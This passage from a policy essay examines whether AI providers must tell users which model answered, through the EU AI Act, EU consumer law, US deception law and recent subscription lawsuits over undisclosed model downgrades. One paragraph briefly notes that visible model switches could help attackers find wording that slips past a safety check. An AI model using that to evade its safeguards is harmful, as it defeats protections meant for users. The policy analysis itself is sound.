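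Still, people do heed some warnings. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings in *Alice in Warningland* (2013). Chrome users clicked past about 70% of warnings about faulty security certificates, but only about a quarter of those about malicious sites. The warnings differed in both design and seriousness, so the comparison doesn't isolate one cause. But it is good evidence that people can take a notice seriously when notices of that kind usually concern a real danger.

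A label can also change how much people trust an answer. In *Influence of Believed AI Involvement on the Perception of Digital Medical Advice* (2024), Reis, Reis and Kunde gave participants identical medical advice and varied only the supposed author. People found the advice less reliable and less empathetic if they thought an AI had been involved. The study compared doctors with AI, not one model with another, but Klesel and Messer's invented star ratings similarly changed how people rated the same model. A prestigious model name could therefore make people less likely to check a wrong answer.

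Telling users how reliable an answer is may help them more than telling them which model wrote it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But…"* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from an AI search engine. When the AI's answers expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. A notice could therefore say that a smaller model answered and that users should check the details, instead of only naming the model.

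### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended it and changed several of its dates. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the duties for high-risk systems moved to 2 December 2027, while the main transparency duties began on 2 August 2026 as planned.

| Provision | Who has to tell whom | What they have to tell them | Applies from |
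|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1) | The chatbot's provider tells its users | That they are dealing with an AI | August 2026 |
| Article 53 | A model's developer tells companies building on it | What the model can and can't do, and technical details | August 2025 |
| Article 13 | A high-risk system's provider tells the organisation using it | How accurate the system is, its limits and how to supervise it | December 2027 or August 2028 |
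| Article 26(11) | That organisation tells the people it makes decisions about | That it is using the system | December 2027 |

None of these provisions gives an ordinary chat user the right to know which model wrote an answer.

Article 50(1) requires only that users be told they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) interpret it, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The Commission says that neither a statement in the terms nor a purely technical description such as "this system uses LLMs" is enough by itself. By that reasoning, a label like "GPT-5 used" probably wouldn't satisfy the duty, even though it names the model.

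According to the guidelines, one clear notice before the first message will usually be enough. Reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier situations, such as when users seek health advice or are in emotional distress. A change of model also matters most in these conversations, but the reminder only has to state that the user is talking to an AI, not that the model has changed. The Commission explains that the duty is partly meant to help people decide how much to trust a system's output. That aim would support naming the model, but the Article doesn't require it.

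Article 50 also requires organisations to tell people when they use an emotion recognition system on them. This probably doesn't cover OpenAI's routing of distressed users, because the Act defines these systems as ones that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A router that analyses typed messages doesn't meet that definition, though one that detected distress from tone of voice might.

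Under Article 53, companies that build on a model get much more information than users do. If a pharmacy chain builds a chatbot on another company's model, the model's developer has to tell the chain about the model's abilities and limits, but the chain doesn't have to tell its customers. The July amendment left the developer's duty in place, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. When OpenAI or Anthropic uses its own model in its own app, there is no other company to inform.

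The rules on high-risk systems come closest to controlling switches between models. The provider of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, must assess it before selling it, and the instructions must describe any changes already planned. If the provider later added a router that sent some applications to a cheaper model, and this affected whether the system complied with the Act, the provider would have to assess it again. The employer would have a good chance of hearing about the change, but the applicants would learn only that the employer had used AI.

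Applicants will have to wait for even that. VdA, a Portuguese law firm, lists 2 December 2027 as the date the rules start for stand-alone high-risk systems, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products. A general assistant doesn't become high-risk just because someone asks it about medicines, so these rules won't cover the ibuprofen question.

### European rules on changing a paid service

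Consumer law gives a subscriber stronger rights than the AI Act does. The EU's digital content directive of 2019, which member states have put into their own laws, covers subscriptions to online services. Under Article 19, a company can change a service during the contract beyond what is needed to keep it working as agreed, but only if:

- the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it
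- the change costs the customer nothing extra
- the company tells the customer about it clearly.

If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the company also has to give reasonable notice in a lasting form, such as an email. The customer then has 30 days to leave without penalty and gets back any money paid for the remaining period. Someone who had paid €120 for a year and left after four months would get €80. This right to leave doesn't apply if the company lets the customer keep the old version at no extra cost.

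Google made this kind of change to its AI Plus plan. According to Romero (2026), in *Gemini AI Plus subscribers will lose access to Pro models next month*, it began emailing subscribers in October that they would lose the Pro models in November. In April the plan had included up to 30 Pro prompts a day. The loss is surely more than minor for someone who bought the plan for Pro, but someone who only used Fast might not notice it. The directive's test is objective, so a court would consider how the change affected the service rather than how upset a particular subscriber was.

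The directive is less clear about a switch that lasts for one message. If the contract describes the service as a set of models with fallbacks, a fallback is part of what the customer bought. If the company promised a particular model and often supplied another, the service may not match the contract. The customer can then ask the company to fix the problem and, if it doesn't, claim a price reduction or sometimes end the contract.

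If a fault appears during a subscription, the directive also generally requires the company to prove that the service was as promised. This matters because subscribers can rarely prove from outside which model answered. But the rule helps only people who suspect a problem and are willing to pursue it over a subscription of perhaps €20 a month.

A separate EU directive on unfair commercial practices forbids companies from misleading consumers, including by leaving out information the average person needs to decide whether to buy. A company that advertised a named model while secretly supplying a cheaper one would probably break this rule. A violation would be much harder to prove if the company had advertised only "Instant" answers.

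### Deception law in the United States

The United States has no federal law on model labels. It relies mainly on the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. Under the commission's 1983 policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their decisions. Leaving out information can also be deceptive if it creates a false impression. Only the commission can enforce the act, so customers who want to sue have to use state laws.

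Two older cases suggest how this might apply to AI. In 2019 AT&T agreed to pay $60 million after the commission accused it of selling "unlimited" data plans but drastically slowing data for customers who had used as little as two gigabytes in a month. That resembles moving a subscriber to a weaker model at an undisclosed limit. In 2020 Apple agreed to pay iPhone owners up to $500 million to settle a lawsuit over secretly slowing phones with worn batteries. Apple denied wrongdoing and said it had slowed the phones to prevent sudden shutdowns. That was a sensible technical reason, but it didn't prevent an expensive lawsuit over the secrecy. Both cases were settled, so neither created a binding rule.

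State laws on chatbots mostly resemble Article 50(1). California and New York, for example, require companion chatbots to tell people in certain situations that they aren't human. California's AI Transparency Act goes further. It requires large providers to embed hidden data in the images, video and audio that their systems produce, including the system's name and version number. The state moved the start date for this requirement to 2 August 2026. The requirement doesn't cover text, so it wouldn't help someone find out which model had told them that their tablets were safe for their kidneys.

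### Lawsuits over reduced service

The lawsuit that comes closest to challenging model substitution is against Perplexity. Daily Journal's *Perplexity sued over alleged cuts to premium AI subscription benefits* (2026) reports that customers sued in California in June. They allege that the company sharply cut access to its Deep Research feature for people on the $20-a-month Pro plan, and sent their questions to less capable models without adequate disclosure. Two users brought the case for a proposed class of customers. According to Law360's *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim*, they also allege that the company cut its service partway through fixed-term contracts without notice. Perplexity has blamed a bug for an earlier mismatch between the models users chose and the models that answered.

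Days earlier, subscriber Karl Kahn had sued Anthropic over its Claude Max plans in *Kahn v Anthropic PBC* (2026). The case is about the amount of usage, not the choice of model. Kahn says customers believed they were getting up to 20 times the usage of a cheaper plan but got much less, according to Mealey's *Man Claims Anthropic's Upgraded Subscriptions Don't Provide Advertised Access* (2026). One of his claims is under California's unfair competition law, which would also suit a complaint about switching models without telling the user.

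Anthropic has asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argues that it never promised fixed amounts of usage, according to the headline of Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*. If that defence succeeds, companies will have a reason to promise as little as possible. A menu entry called "High" commits a company to less than one that names a model, so names that are easier to understand may also reduce the company's legal risk.

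Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI on 1 June under the state's deceptive practices law. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes a case about marketing ChatGPT as safe, not switching models. But the same kind of law could apply if a company announced that it sent people in distress to a more careful model but often didn't. No court appears to have decided yet whether an undisclosed change of model is deceptive.

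### Whether companies should have to disclose every switch

The main argument for a duty to tell users about a switch is that every other protection depends on knowing it happened. Users who don't know can't check the answer more carefully, cancel the subscription or use their consumer rights. Competition doesn't protect them either, because customers can't leave a company over something they never notice.

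Security is the most serious objection to telling users about a switch, because a visible switch helps attackers find wording that gets past a check. But Anthropic, which has some of the strongest reasons to worry about this, now shows even the fallbacks it once planned to hide. A company can also reduce the risk by disclosing that the model changed but not exactly which words caused it. A narrow exception for suspected attacks would be reasonable if the company had to report its use to a regulator.

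Commercial secrecy is a weaker objection. Naming the model that answered reveals little about how a router works, and GitHub already does it for every response. A small company may not want rivals to know which supplier it uses, but it could still tell customers that a smaller backup model answered.

Too many notices would be a problem, and the number depends on what counts as a switch. Many models adjust their reasoning to each message, so a rule covering every change of effort could put a notice on nearly every answer. Suppose a product changes the model or effort 300 times in 1,000 messages, but only five of those changes give users less than they selected. If users saw a notice for all 300, they would learn to ignore them, including the five that matter. The Commission warns about this effect, "banner blindness", in its guidelines.

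A better rule would require a small label on every answer, and a notice only when the user gets a weaker model or less reasoning than they chose or their plan includes. The notice should explain the consequence in plain words, for example that a smaller model answered because the user's allowance ran out, and that this model is more likely to miss a drug interaction. For someone in distress, the label could appear without an explanation.

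A rule like this would also need to require records, because outside tests often miss occasional substitutions and reduced effort. Without records, a company that broke the rule on one answer in a hundred would probably never be caught. Companies would have to log the model and effort setting for each answer, let users download the log for their own conversations, and let regulators compare a sample of the log with what the servers ran. The log would take up very little space.
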